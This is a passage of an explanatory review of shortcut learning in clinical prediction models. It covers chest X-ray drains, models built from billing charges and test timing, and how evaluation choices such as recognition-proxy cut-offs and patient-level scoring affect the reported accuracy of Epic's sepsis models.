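On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as any other method. Adding distance correlation removed more of the encoding of sex, bringing the accuracy of reading it close to the 50% expected by chance, but raised the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans, where the shortcut was artificial.

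Without rebalancing, distance correlation failed on the X-rays, probably because the penalty conflicts with the training data. When disease and sex nearly always coincide, features that predict them well cannot be independent. The mutual-information method overcame this conflict but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

All these methods require developers to know the shortcut in advance and have it labeled in the training data. Citing DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 work, Müller and Berens also warn that a model may switch to another shortcut after developers suppress the first.

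### Correcting the score instead of the features

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* proposes adjusting a model's scores and leaving its features unchanged. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the patients it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group, so if pneumothorax is common among training patients with drains, the model learns a high starting risk for them. The adjustment recalculates every score as if pneumothorax were equally common in patients with and without drains.

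Suppose that 75% of training patients with drains and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax, and let π be the prevalence in a patient's group. Multiplying the odds of a patient's score by (1 − π)/π adjusts the score to a common prevalence of 50%. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.5, a risk of 33%. A patient without a drain and a score of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, which become 2, a risk of 67%, so this patient now ranks higher than the one with the drain.

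The researchers fitted a separate correction for each group, giving patients with and without pneumothorax equal weight. They tested it on Stanford images in an easy comparison, where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and a hard one, where patients had either a pneumothorax and no drain or a drain and no pneumothorax. For an ordinary network, the correction raised the AUROC in the hard comparison from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered it in the easy one from 0.995 to 0.73. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data gave 0.45 in the hard comparison and 0.81 in the easy one. The network's features therefore still contained information about the lungs, even though its original scores mostly reflected whether a drain was present.

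With a frozen foundation model, MedImageInsight, the hard AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 and the easy AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73. If drains no longer mattered and pneumothoraces were equally visible in both groups, the two AUROCs should be similar. The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain counted as evidence against a pneumothorax. Alternatively, a pneumothorax may be easier to see before a drain has removed the air. Either explanation is hard to check because the test set had only 100 images.

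The method also requires a person or another model to determine whether each new patient has a drain. It changes how patients with drains rank against patients without them, but not the order within either group. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the correction could raise sensitivity at a fixed threshold, but the AUROC would stay the same.

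## Models given only records of what clinicians did

In the image experiments, researchers removed a trace of care and measured how well the model still worked. Several studies of hospital records instead withheld every measurement of the patient's body and kept only what clinicians ordered, when they ordered it, or whether they ordered it. The AUROC of such a model measures how well clinicians' behavior alone predicts an outcome.

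### The first day's charges

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used itemized billing charges from 42.9 million admissions of more than a day at 973 US hospitals. Each charge identifies a test, drug or service but not its result, and the database contains no vital signs or notes. One heart attack patient's charges for the first day included two troponin tests, two blood cultures, a heart ultrasound, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring.

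The researchers compared three sets of inputs. The smallest contained only age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance. The next added information available when the patient arrived, such as whether the admission was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. The largest also included every charge from the first calendar day. The table compares the AUROCs of models using the largest set with those of models that Rajkomar and colleagues built in 2018 from the full records of two hospitals.

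| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charge models used about 120 items per patient, compared with about 217,000 for the full-record models, according to *Behind the paper*, the researchers' commentary. The charge data also covered less time. For a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m., the charge models had half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data.

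The models given only charges had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for those given the full record. They achieved 87% of the full-record models' advantage over chance (0.39 of 0.45), but put 11% of patient pairs in the wrong order instead of 5%. The gap of 0.06 does not measure what vital signs and test results add, because the two sets of models also had different patients and designs. Lee and colleagues' Seoul study allowed a fairer comparison by adding the results to the orders for the same patients, which raised the AUROC by 0.08.

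Clinicians' judgment also doesn't account for all of the 0.89. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that models without any charges captured most of the signal in the full-record models, presumably because age and emergency admission predict a good deal. Many charges are also for routine care.

The researchers then trained a separate model only on heart attack patients, and it predicted the outcomes of later heart attack admissions better than the general model did. They suggest that the same order means different things in different contexts, which makes it harder to infer doctors' thinking with a model trained on all patients. That is plausible, but a specialized model could also do better because age or kidney disease affects heart attack patients differently. The researchers selected these patients by a billing category that hospitals assign after discharge, so a hospital would need another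 way to choose the right model on the first day.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues want any model meant to guide individual decisions to beat these charge-only scores first. This baseline is informative and easy to compute, but beating it does not prove that a model relies on more than clinicians' behavior. A full-record model could exceed 0.89 by using finer traces of care, such as the hour of each order or the wording of a nurse's note. Conversely, a model that used only vital signs could score below 0.89 and still identify patients nobody was worried about yet.

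### The time of a test against its result

Sicker patients have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the data for 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients whom anesthesiologists had put in class 4, for severe and life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select an unusually sick group.

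Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared this kind of information with the test results. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For each patient and each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they picked one test at random from that year and looked up the previous test of the same kind, if there was one. They then predicted whether the patient was alive three years after the year ended.

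Every prediction model included age, sex and race. One version added the test results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. Another added the hour and weekday of the tests and the time between them, and a third version added both sets of variables. The models could fit curves as well as straight lines, because very high and very low values can both be dangerous.

The researchers could build models with two consecutive results for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of them, neither the results nor their timing predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the remaining 174 tests (68%). But the combination beat either one alone for 127 tests, so timing usually added to the result instead of replacing it. The best single predictor was the interval since the previous test for 76 tests, the result for 56 and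 the hour of the day for 47.

The white blood cell count, which often rises with infection, is their main example:

| White blood cell test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal result, 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Low result, 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| High result, 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal result, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low result, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
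| High result, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

A patient with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. was more likely to die than one with an abnormal count in the afternoon. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. But the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals also draw blood routinely in the early morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds. A test at 4 a.m. may therefore mean only that the patient is in a hospital bed, while many of the people tested at 4 p.m. are visiting a clinic. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some of the association but not all of it.

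The same review describes how this can mislead research on the body. At least part of an apparent daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

The mere presence of a test in the record was associated with either higher or lower survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Tested patients had higher survival for 22 of those, which were tests typical of routine checkups, such as cholesterol.

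The models were deliberately simple, and the 68% figure applies to one kind of test at a time. A single potassium result is a weak predictor of three-year survival, so other predictors can easily outperform it. A model with fifty results and a list of diagnoses might gain much less from the hour of the order. The finding extends to a shorter period, since timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than the results did for 56 of 70 tests.

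### Adding or isolating the fact of measurement

More recent studies have changed the inputs to prediction models. In *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025), Sim, Hahn and colleagues worked with a commercial early warning score that estimates a hospital ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest, death or unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. Several of them work for the company that developed the score. The data came from 6,039 stays at a Korean hospital where the score had run in silent mode, and 217 of the patients deteriorated.

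The researchers built two experimental versions. One received only age and five vital signs, and its AUROC was 0.831. The other also received a yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but no results, and its AUROC was 0.849. The improvement is real but small, and both versions were weak compared with the commercial score, which reached 0.896 when the researchers gave it only age and the same vital signs. Knowing whether tests were ordered may add less to a model that makes better use of the vital signs.

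Clinicians ordered lactate much less often for patients who did not deteriorate. The result was missing for 83% of them, compared with 7% of those who deteriorated. Part of this gap comes from the mix of wards, because obstetrics and gynecology supplied 64% of the stays but only 10 of the 217 deteriorations. The mix of wards can't explain the whole gap, because only 972 stable patients had a lactate result. Even if all 972 had been on the internal medicine wards, half of the stable patients there would still have had none.

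Sim and colleagues also tried filling in the missing results. The commercial score assigns a normal value to a patient without an earlier result, and with the real laboratory data its AUROC was 0.918. This fell to 0.883 with random values close to the observed average, and to 0.827 with a standard statistical method for estimating missing data. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of informative presence. But the score reached 0.896 on vital signs alone, without results or any sign of testing, so losing that information cannot by itself push the AUROC below 0.896. The filled-in values must also have made its predictions worse.

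Bernstorff, Hansen and colleagues (2024) found much less signal in whether measurements were taken. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a Danish study, they predicted which psychiatric patients would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The AUROC was 0.84 with the full data and 0.60 when the inputs showed only whether each measurement existed. They used this comparison to check for what they call bias by intensity of monitoring, where a model works only because doctors already suspect the disease, and concluded that the bias was not severe.

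Two features of the study help explain the difference. At 86% of the visits for which the model made a prediction, the patient had had an HbA1c test, a measure of average blood sugar, in the previous five years, so whether a test existed could do little to distinguish patients. The outcome was also a blood sugar result above a fixed limit, often years later, so it depended less on a doctor's worry on the day of the visit than the outcome in the Korean study did. However, the check covered only whether a measurement existed, not how often or how recently doctors had tested the patient, and the interval between tests was the most useful single variable in the Boston data. A model with only age, sex and average HbA1c had an AUROC of 0.82, which is stronger reassurance than the check.

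Another way to check is to exclude outcomes that occur soon after a test. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used the blood tests of patients with myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict complications over two years. A test shortly before a diagnosis may belong to the investigation that led to it, so they repeated the evaluation without any complication recorded in the first 90 days. The AUROC for death hardly changed, and for the other seven groups of complications it fell by 0.03 to 0.06. The model was therefore doing more than detecting investigations already under way. Its predictions could still reflect that sicker patients tend to have more tests for years, because every day with a blood test remained a separate entry in its input.

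### An order as the top feature

Doctors' suspicions can change from day to day after surgery. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues (2025) trained models on 64,978 operations in Bern. The discharge diagnoses included a bacterial infection in 19% of cases. On the first day after surgery, the most important input was whether a clinician had requested a creatinine test. The odds that doctors ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were also higher for patients with an infection, and by day 7 they were six times as high as for patients without one.

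The researchers interpret such requests as signs of clinical suspicion. This interpretation fits best from day 3 onward, when the link between infection and test ordering was clearest. A creatinine request on day 1 may reflect the size of the operation more than clinical suspicion, because surgeons often order routine blood tests after major procedures.

Guillen-Ramirez and colleagues also compared their model with doctors, using a new or changed antibiotic as a proxy for recognizing an infection. Among 127 infected patients who stayed at least a week, the model had flagged 78% by day 2, while doctors had started or changed antibiotics for only 38%. This comparison may make the model look much faster than it is. It includes no uninfected patients, so false alarms don't count against the model. The discharge codes don't give onset dates, so some of these infections may have begun after day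 2, when there was nothing yet to treat. Most importantly, a doctor who suspects an infection usually orders tests before antibiotics, and the model's inputs included test requests, so its flags could be based on the doctor's suspicion and still come before the prescription.

### Whether a full model relies on the orders

If a model achieves a high AUROC from orders alone, then orders are sufficient for that level of prediction, but a model with the whole record doesn't necessarily rely on them, because different inputs can carry the same information. If severe illness both lowers blood pressure and prompts clinicians to order a lactate test, a model may predict well from either, and a model that has both may use them in any proportion.

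*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether, within 12 hours, a patient in cardiac intensive care will start certain drugs that support the circulation, go on a ventilator or die. Of its 86 inputs, 29 describe the care process, such as which measurements are missing, how old the latest nursing note is and how long the patient has been in the unit. Boulanger retrained the system on different groups of inputs and tested every version on the same patients.

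| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 86 | 0.815 |
| The 29 care-process inputs | 0.767 |
| The other 57 | 0.808 |

The care-process inputs alone provide 85% of the full system's advantage over chance and the other inputs alone provide 98%, so much of the predictive information in the two groups overlaps. Removing the care-process inputs lowered the score by only 0.007, which is within the range by which some component models' scores changed when Boulanger retrained them.

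The system's explanations give a very different impression. They use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction f(x) into contributions from the individual inputs,

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ₈₆,

where φ₀ is the average prediction and each other φ is the contribution of one input. In a sample of 180 alerts, the largest contribution came from a feature about timing or record-keeping in 42% of cases and from a missing-data indicator in another 23%. Time since admission led in 38% of alerts and the absence of a lactate result in 22%. Anyone who had only these figures might expect the system to fail without its care-process inputs, but the retrained version did nearly as well.

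The attributions also cover only one of the system's three component models. They rank features by the size of their contribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk, so the leading feature in an alert may have lowered it. The alerts in the sample required a predicted risk of only 2.3%, below the average of 4.4%, so some of the patients were probably not in much danger. Time since admission is also hardly a clinician's decision. Even a perfect attribution would only describe how the model computed its score, not why a doctor ordered the lactate test.

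The retraining experiment isn't conclusive either, because the 57 remaining inputs still carry information about what clinicians did. When a laboratory result is missing, the software substitutes the midpoint of the test's range, and a model could easily learn that several values at their exact midpoints indicate missing results. The software also shrinks results as they age. A lactate of 4 from four hours ago enters the model as 2, so the number partly reflects when somebody last ordered the test. Boulanger acknowledges that physiological inputs can carry such information indirectly, so the small loss of 0.007 does not show how well the system would perform without any information about clinicians' behavior.

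The outcome, starting a circulatory drug or a ventilator, is also a clinical decision, often made by the same team that ordered the tests. A lactate order at 09:00 and a drug at 11:00 may be two steps of one response to a deteriorating patient, and a model that connects them is partly predicting what the team will do next. But staff also have good medical reasons to measure such a patient more often, so the same correlation would appear if the orders merely tracked severity. Boulanger notes that separating these explanations would require the time when a clinician first became concerned, and knows of no substitute for it in past records that is not itself a care-process signal.

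## Sepsis models scored before and after clinicians act

To test whether a sepsis model works before clinicians act, researchers use the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order as a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis. They discard every prediction made after that order and score the model on the rest. The results depend heavily on when they say sepsis began and on how they reduce hundreds of predictions per patient to a single number.

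### When sepsis begins, according to the label

Most of the recent studies date the onset of sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and failing organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counts an infection as suspected if clinicians order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. It counts organs as failing if the patient's SOFA score, which adds up points for poorly working lungs, kidneys and other organs, rises by two or more between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

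A two-point rise in the surgical patient's SOFA score at 17:00 would complete the criteria. A patient whom nobody cultures or treats never counts as a case, a limit that Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

The criteria also allow different interpretations of when sepsis begins. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* applied three interpretations to one intensive care database and found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis. The choice of interpretation changed the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, while the best model outperformed the others by 1 to 5 points.

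Even a correct forecast of Sepsis-3 onset may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). By that standard, an alert four hours before onset is three hours late. But all eight patients developed sepsis, so the survey couldn't measure how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them.

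In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) object that many models are circular because their inputs include the clinical criteria that define the label. They propose asking attending physicians every day whether each patient has sepsis. This would give researchers a label separate from those criteria, but it would still be a clinician's judgment, and a daily answer cannot date the onset to the hour.

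### ESM v1 at other hospitals

Epic Systems built ESM v1, a logistic regression, on records from three health care organizations. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics, so the score can rise because a doctor has already started treating an infection.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. All but 183 of those 843 patients had received antibiotics promptly anyway, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of the patients with sepsis.

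Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The model also scored low outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

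### Discarding the predictions made after treatment began

The 2021 study counted every prediction made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, including those made after doctors had started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured performance without the predictions made after treatment began. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the case met either of two US government definitions, one for disease surveillance and one for judging the quality of hospital care, rather than Sepsis-3.

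The researchers treated the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Each hospitalization's score was the highest the model gave before the cut-off. The researchers also built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

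| Predictions included | ESM v1 AUROC | ESM v1 PPV | ESM v1 sensitivity | Comparison model AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% | – |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% | 0.51 |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so flagging patients at random would also have given a PPV of about 5%. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described the accuracy before treatment as no better than a coin toss, and its headline suggested that the model might be "cribbing doctors' suspicions". The coin toss description fits the bottom row. The drop in accuracy alone is not enough to support the suggestion about cribbing, because the comparison model's accuracy dropped too.

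ESM v1's AUROC fell by 0.15 when the cut-off moved from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment. The comparison model, which didn't use orders, lost 0.09, but it should have lost nothing if reliance on orders explained the whole drop. Losses of AUROC don't divide neatly into causes, but more than half of ESM v1's loss probably has little to do with orders. The 0.06 difference between the two losses is better evidence that ESM v1 relied on orders than the full 0.15 is. The comparison model may also have picked up some clinician behavior through the nursing scores.

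Part of the loss must come from having less data. The median patient with sepsis had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when the criteria were met, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore grouped the patients with sepsis by how many orders they had at that point. ESM v1 did worse before treatment in every group, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. Prediction is also harder at the earlier cut-off because the illness has had less time to show.

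The drop in AUROC also depended on which order was used as the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.61 for predictions made before the first fluids, which doctors ordered in only 29% of the cases and typically after the criteria were met, but 0.53 for predictions made before the first blood culture. How early the orders came doesn't fully explain these differences, because the AUROC fell further with the cut-off at cultures than at antibiotics, even though the median culture order came 46 minutes before the criteria were met and the median antibiotic order 55 minutes before. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make the culture order a better marker of when the chart begins to reflect that suspicion.

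### A random model with an AUROC of 0.05

There is another reason to be careful with these figures, and it lies in the use of each patient's highest score. Suppose a model produces random numbers. One patient has m predictions and another has n, and any of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest. If the first patient has sepsis and the second does not, the model ranks them correctly with probability

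m / (m + n).

At Michigan, the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, and the median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours. With a prediction every 20 minutes, the patient with sepsis has 15 predictions and the patient without sepsis has 258, so the random model's AUROC is 15/273, or 0.05. If all predictions until discharge count, the patient with sepsis has 268 hours of predictions, and the same model's AUROC is 0.76.

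Real scores change slowly from one prediction to the next, so the distortion is much weaker than this, but it still raises the 0.87 in the top row and lowers the figures beneath it. Kamran and colleagues report the times of orders only for patients with sepsis, which suggests that the other patients' scores were counted until discharge in every row. If so, an earlier cut-off would lower any model's AUROC by giving the patients with sepsis fewer chances at a high score. That may be why the AUROC of ESM v1 was below 0.5.

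Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured this distortion in 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis also tended to have longer records than patients with sepsis had before onset. When the researchers cut the non-sepsis records to similar lengths, the AUROC based on highest scores rose by 0.08 for the same model and hospital.

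### ESM v2 at four health systems

ESM v2 combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used ESM v1. Wong and colleagues evaluated ESM v2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems that had each retrained it. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 encounters (3.3%).

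The first AUROC uses the highest score before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The second uses the highest score before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, or before Sepsis-3 if no order preceded it. The PPVs below are for the threshold that gave each site a sensitivity of 60%, and the lead times are medians for correctly flagged patients.

| Site | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before first order | PPV | Lead time to Sepsis-3 | Lead time to first order |
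|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The earlier cut-off lowered ESM v2's AUROC by no more than 0.03 at any site. ESM v2 also outperformed ESM v1 on the same patients at every site, so the new version is clearly better. But the increase from 0.47 to 0.80 or more overstates the improvement because the evaluation also changed. When Wong and colleagues rescored ESM v1 at the four sites, its AUROC before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria was between 0.65 and 0.84. Kamran and colleagues had found a lower AUROC of 0.62, using a different sepsis label and only inpatients.

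Besides their AUROCs, the sites differed in the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases, which was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A threshold copied from one hospital to another could therefore miss many cases or produce many false alerts. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognizing infections patients arrive with than infections that begin in the hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

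The mix of patients without sepsis probably matters too. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter lasted about five hours, so most of these patients went home the same day, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC of ESM v2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham was 0.89 for all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the higher AUROC comes from distinguishing patients who need a hospital bed from those who do not, which the staff must decide anyway.

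ESM v2 also depends on clinicians ordering a complete blood count. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless the result is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without that result. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% at the other sites. A hospital that relied on the model would have had no usable warning for those patients.

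### Live alerts and the orders that define sepsis

Clinicians at all four sites saw the alerts during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, and these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 label. A patient with failing organs but no infection might then count as a case of sepsis that the model had predicted. The same orders also served as the proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis, so any alert that prompted them would be counted as coming before recognition.

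Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but point out that the share of patients with sepsis stayed in line with past rates after ESM v2 went live. The four systems had also previously used ESM v1 for alerts and changed nothing else in the workflow. Stable incidence makes it unlikely that the new alerts created many extra cases. However, alerts from ESM v1 may already have affected the past rates, and an alert that only leads clinicians to place an order sooner does not change the number of cases.

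Results from hospitals where nobody saw the scores are more reassuring. Mass General Brigham ran ESM v2 in silent mode and found an AUROC of 0.89. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86 from a silent evaluation near Boston. Both fall within the range of the four live sites, so live alerts are probably not the main reason for the high AUROCs.

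### The same model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues scored ESM v2 against three definitions of sepsis, including SEP-1, the federal definition used to judge hospital care, and Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public health surveillance.

| Definition | What starts the clock | Median time from arrival | Share of encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Cultures, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 1.7 hours | 2.0% | 0.85 |
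| Sepsis-3 | Cultures or antibiotics | 4.1 hours | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 5.8 hours | 1.2% | 0.94 |

The AUROC was higher for definitions that placed sepsis onset later, even though the hospitals had trained the model to predict Sepsis-3. Each definition also selects different patients, so timing may not fully explain the difference. The model has a further advantage in predicting SEP-1 because the SEP-1 criteria consist largely of vital signs and laboratory values, which are also among the model's inputs. Schamoni and colleagues describe this circularity.

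Dutta and colleagues then repeated the method of Kamran and colleagues, discarding predictions made after certain orders. They reported no significant loss of performance. For Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event, a cut-off at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference. Little difference was possible, because those orders already helped define the time of sepsis onset in this study, so few predictions can have fallen between the order and onset. Under SEP-1, where the onset time does not depend on orders, the AUROC fell slightly.

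A lactate order is not part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and using it as the cut-off lowered the AUROC substantially, from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop could mean that the model relies on clinicians' suspicion, but it may be due more to the change in patients than to the loss of information. The area under the precision–recall curve, which tends to rise when the outcome is more common, increased from 0.24 to 0.38, probably because this analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate order at some point. These patients are sicker and more alike than the people who go home from the emergency department, so they are harder for any model to rank.

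### One score per patient or one per prediction

Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, and a hospital stay can produce hundreds of predictions. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The hospitals used Epic's general version of ESM v2 rather than a locally trained one.

For the patient-level score, the researchers took the highest prediction in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. For the prediction-level score, they took each patient's highest prediction from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They repeated this every hour from the second hour onward.

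| Method | AUROC | PPV | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient level | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The patient-level method treats patients with and without sepsis differently. If a patient triggers false alarms all morning and develops sepsis that night, the morning's alarms are not counted. Patients without sepsis are scored on their whole stay, but here their median stay was only 4.7 hours, or about 19 predictions. A patient with a full eight hours before sepsis had 32. The random model would rank two such patients correctly with probability 32/51, or 0.63. At Michigan, the same arithmetic lowered the model's score because patients without sepsis stayed for days.

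Tuttle and colleagues got the 0.62 by calculating a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaging them. That method leaves out any accuracy the model gains from the fact that sepsis usually begins early (72% of the cases began within 12 hours), so the 0.62 is not the model's true AUROC either. Other prediction-level results are much higher. The AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85 at the four health systems, and the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Local training may explain part of that difference.

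PPV is more consistently low. At the four systems, only 3% to 5% of predictions above the threshold preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals often mute a model for some hours after an alert to spare staff repeated alerts, but in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute the model during the hours just before sepsis, when a warning would be most useful.

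The appropriate scoring method depends on how the hospital uses the output. A patient-level score suits a watchlist that a patient joins once, if researchers compare stays of similar length. For alerts that interrupt nurses, the prediction-level PPV is closer to what they experience. Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2 against recognition proxies only at the patient level, so their results of 0.80 to 0.90 don't show how often an individual alert before the first order would be right.

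### What a recognition proxy can establish

Ending the evaluation at a recognition proxy measures only how well the model ranked patients before a certain order appeared in the chart. If the model still ranked them well, it did not need that order. If it did no better than chance, the hospital has no evidence that the model can warn anyone before that point, whatever the reason for the failure. That conclusion holds for ESM v1 at Michigan even if most of the drop in its performance came from scarce data and the scoring method.

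The size of the drop in performance is a poor measure of how much the model depends on clinicians' actions. Yang and colleagues point out that the cut-off also changes which patients remain, how far ahead the model must predict and how common the outcome is. They recommend using comparable patients and time spans where possible, and repeating the analysis with other plausible proxies. A note that mentions suspected infection may come earlier than an order, but clinicians write such notes inconsistently and often late. The time of antibiotics is clear, but it comes after clinicians have decided to treat.

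Routine orders can set the cut-off too early. At Michigan, 38% of the lactate orders for patients with sepsis came from order sets, preset bundles of tests and treatments. If some of those orders were routine, the cut-off excluded predictions made before anyone was worried, including some warnings that might have helped.

Other researchers keep all the predictions and record what clinicians had already done. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) counts how many of a model's correct predictions followed intravenous antibiotics or a blood culture in the previous 72 hours. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* divides patients with sepsis by whether staff ordered sepsis screening within 30 minutes of triage, the first assessment on arrival. The model identified 97.5% of the 1,671 patients for whom staff ordered screening within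 that time and 76% of the other 2,150. The model made every prediction at triage, so having less data earlier in a visit cannot explain the gap, although the second group may have had milder or less typical symptoms. The 76% is more useful because it covers the patients an alert could help, but it has to be read together with the false alarms.

None of these methods shows when a clinician first suspected sepsis, so an alert that comes before the order may still be a response to a nurse's worry. Yang and colleagues therefore want a separate reference standard for any claim that a model detected a change first. Reviewers would see the record only as it stood at a given time, without the later care or outcome, and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course.

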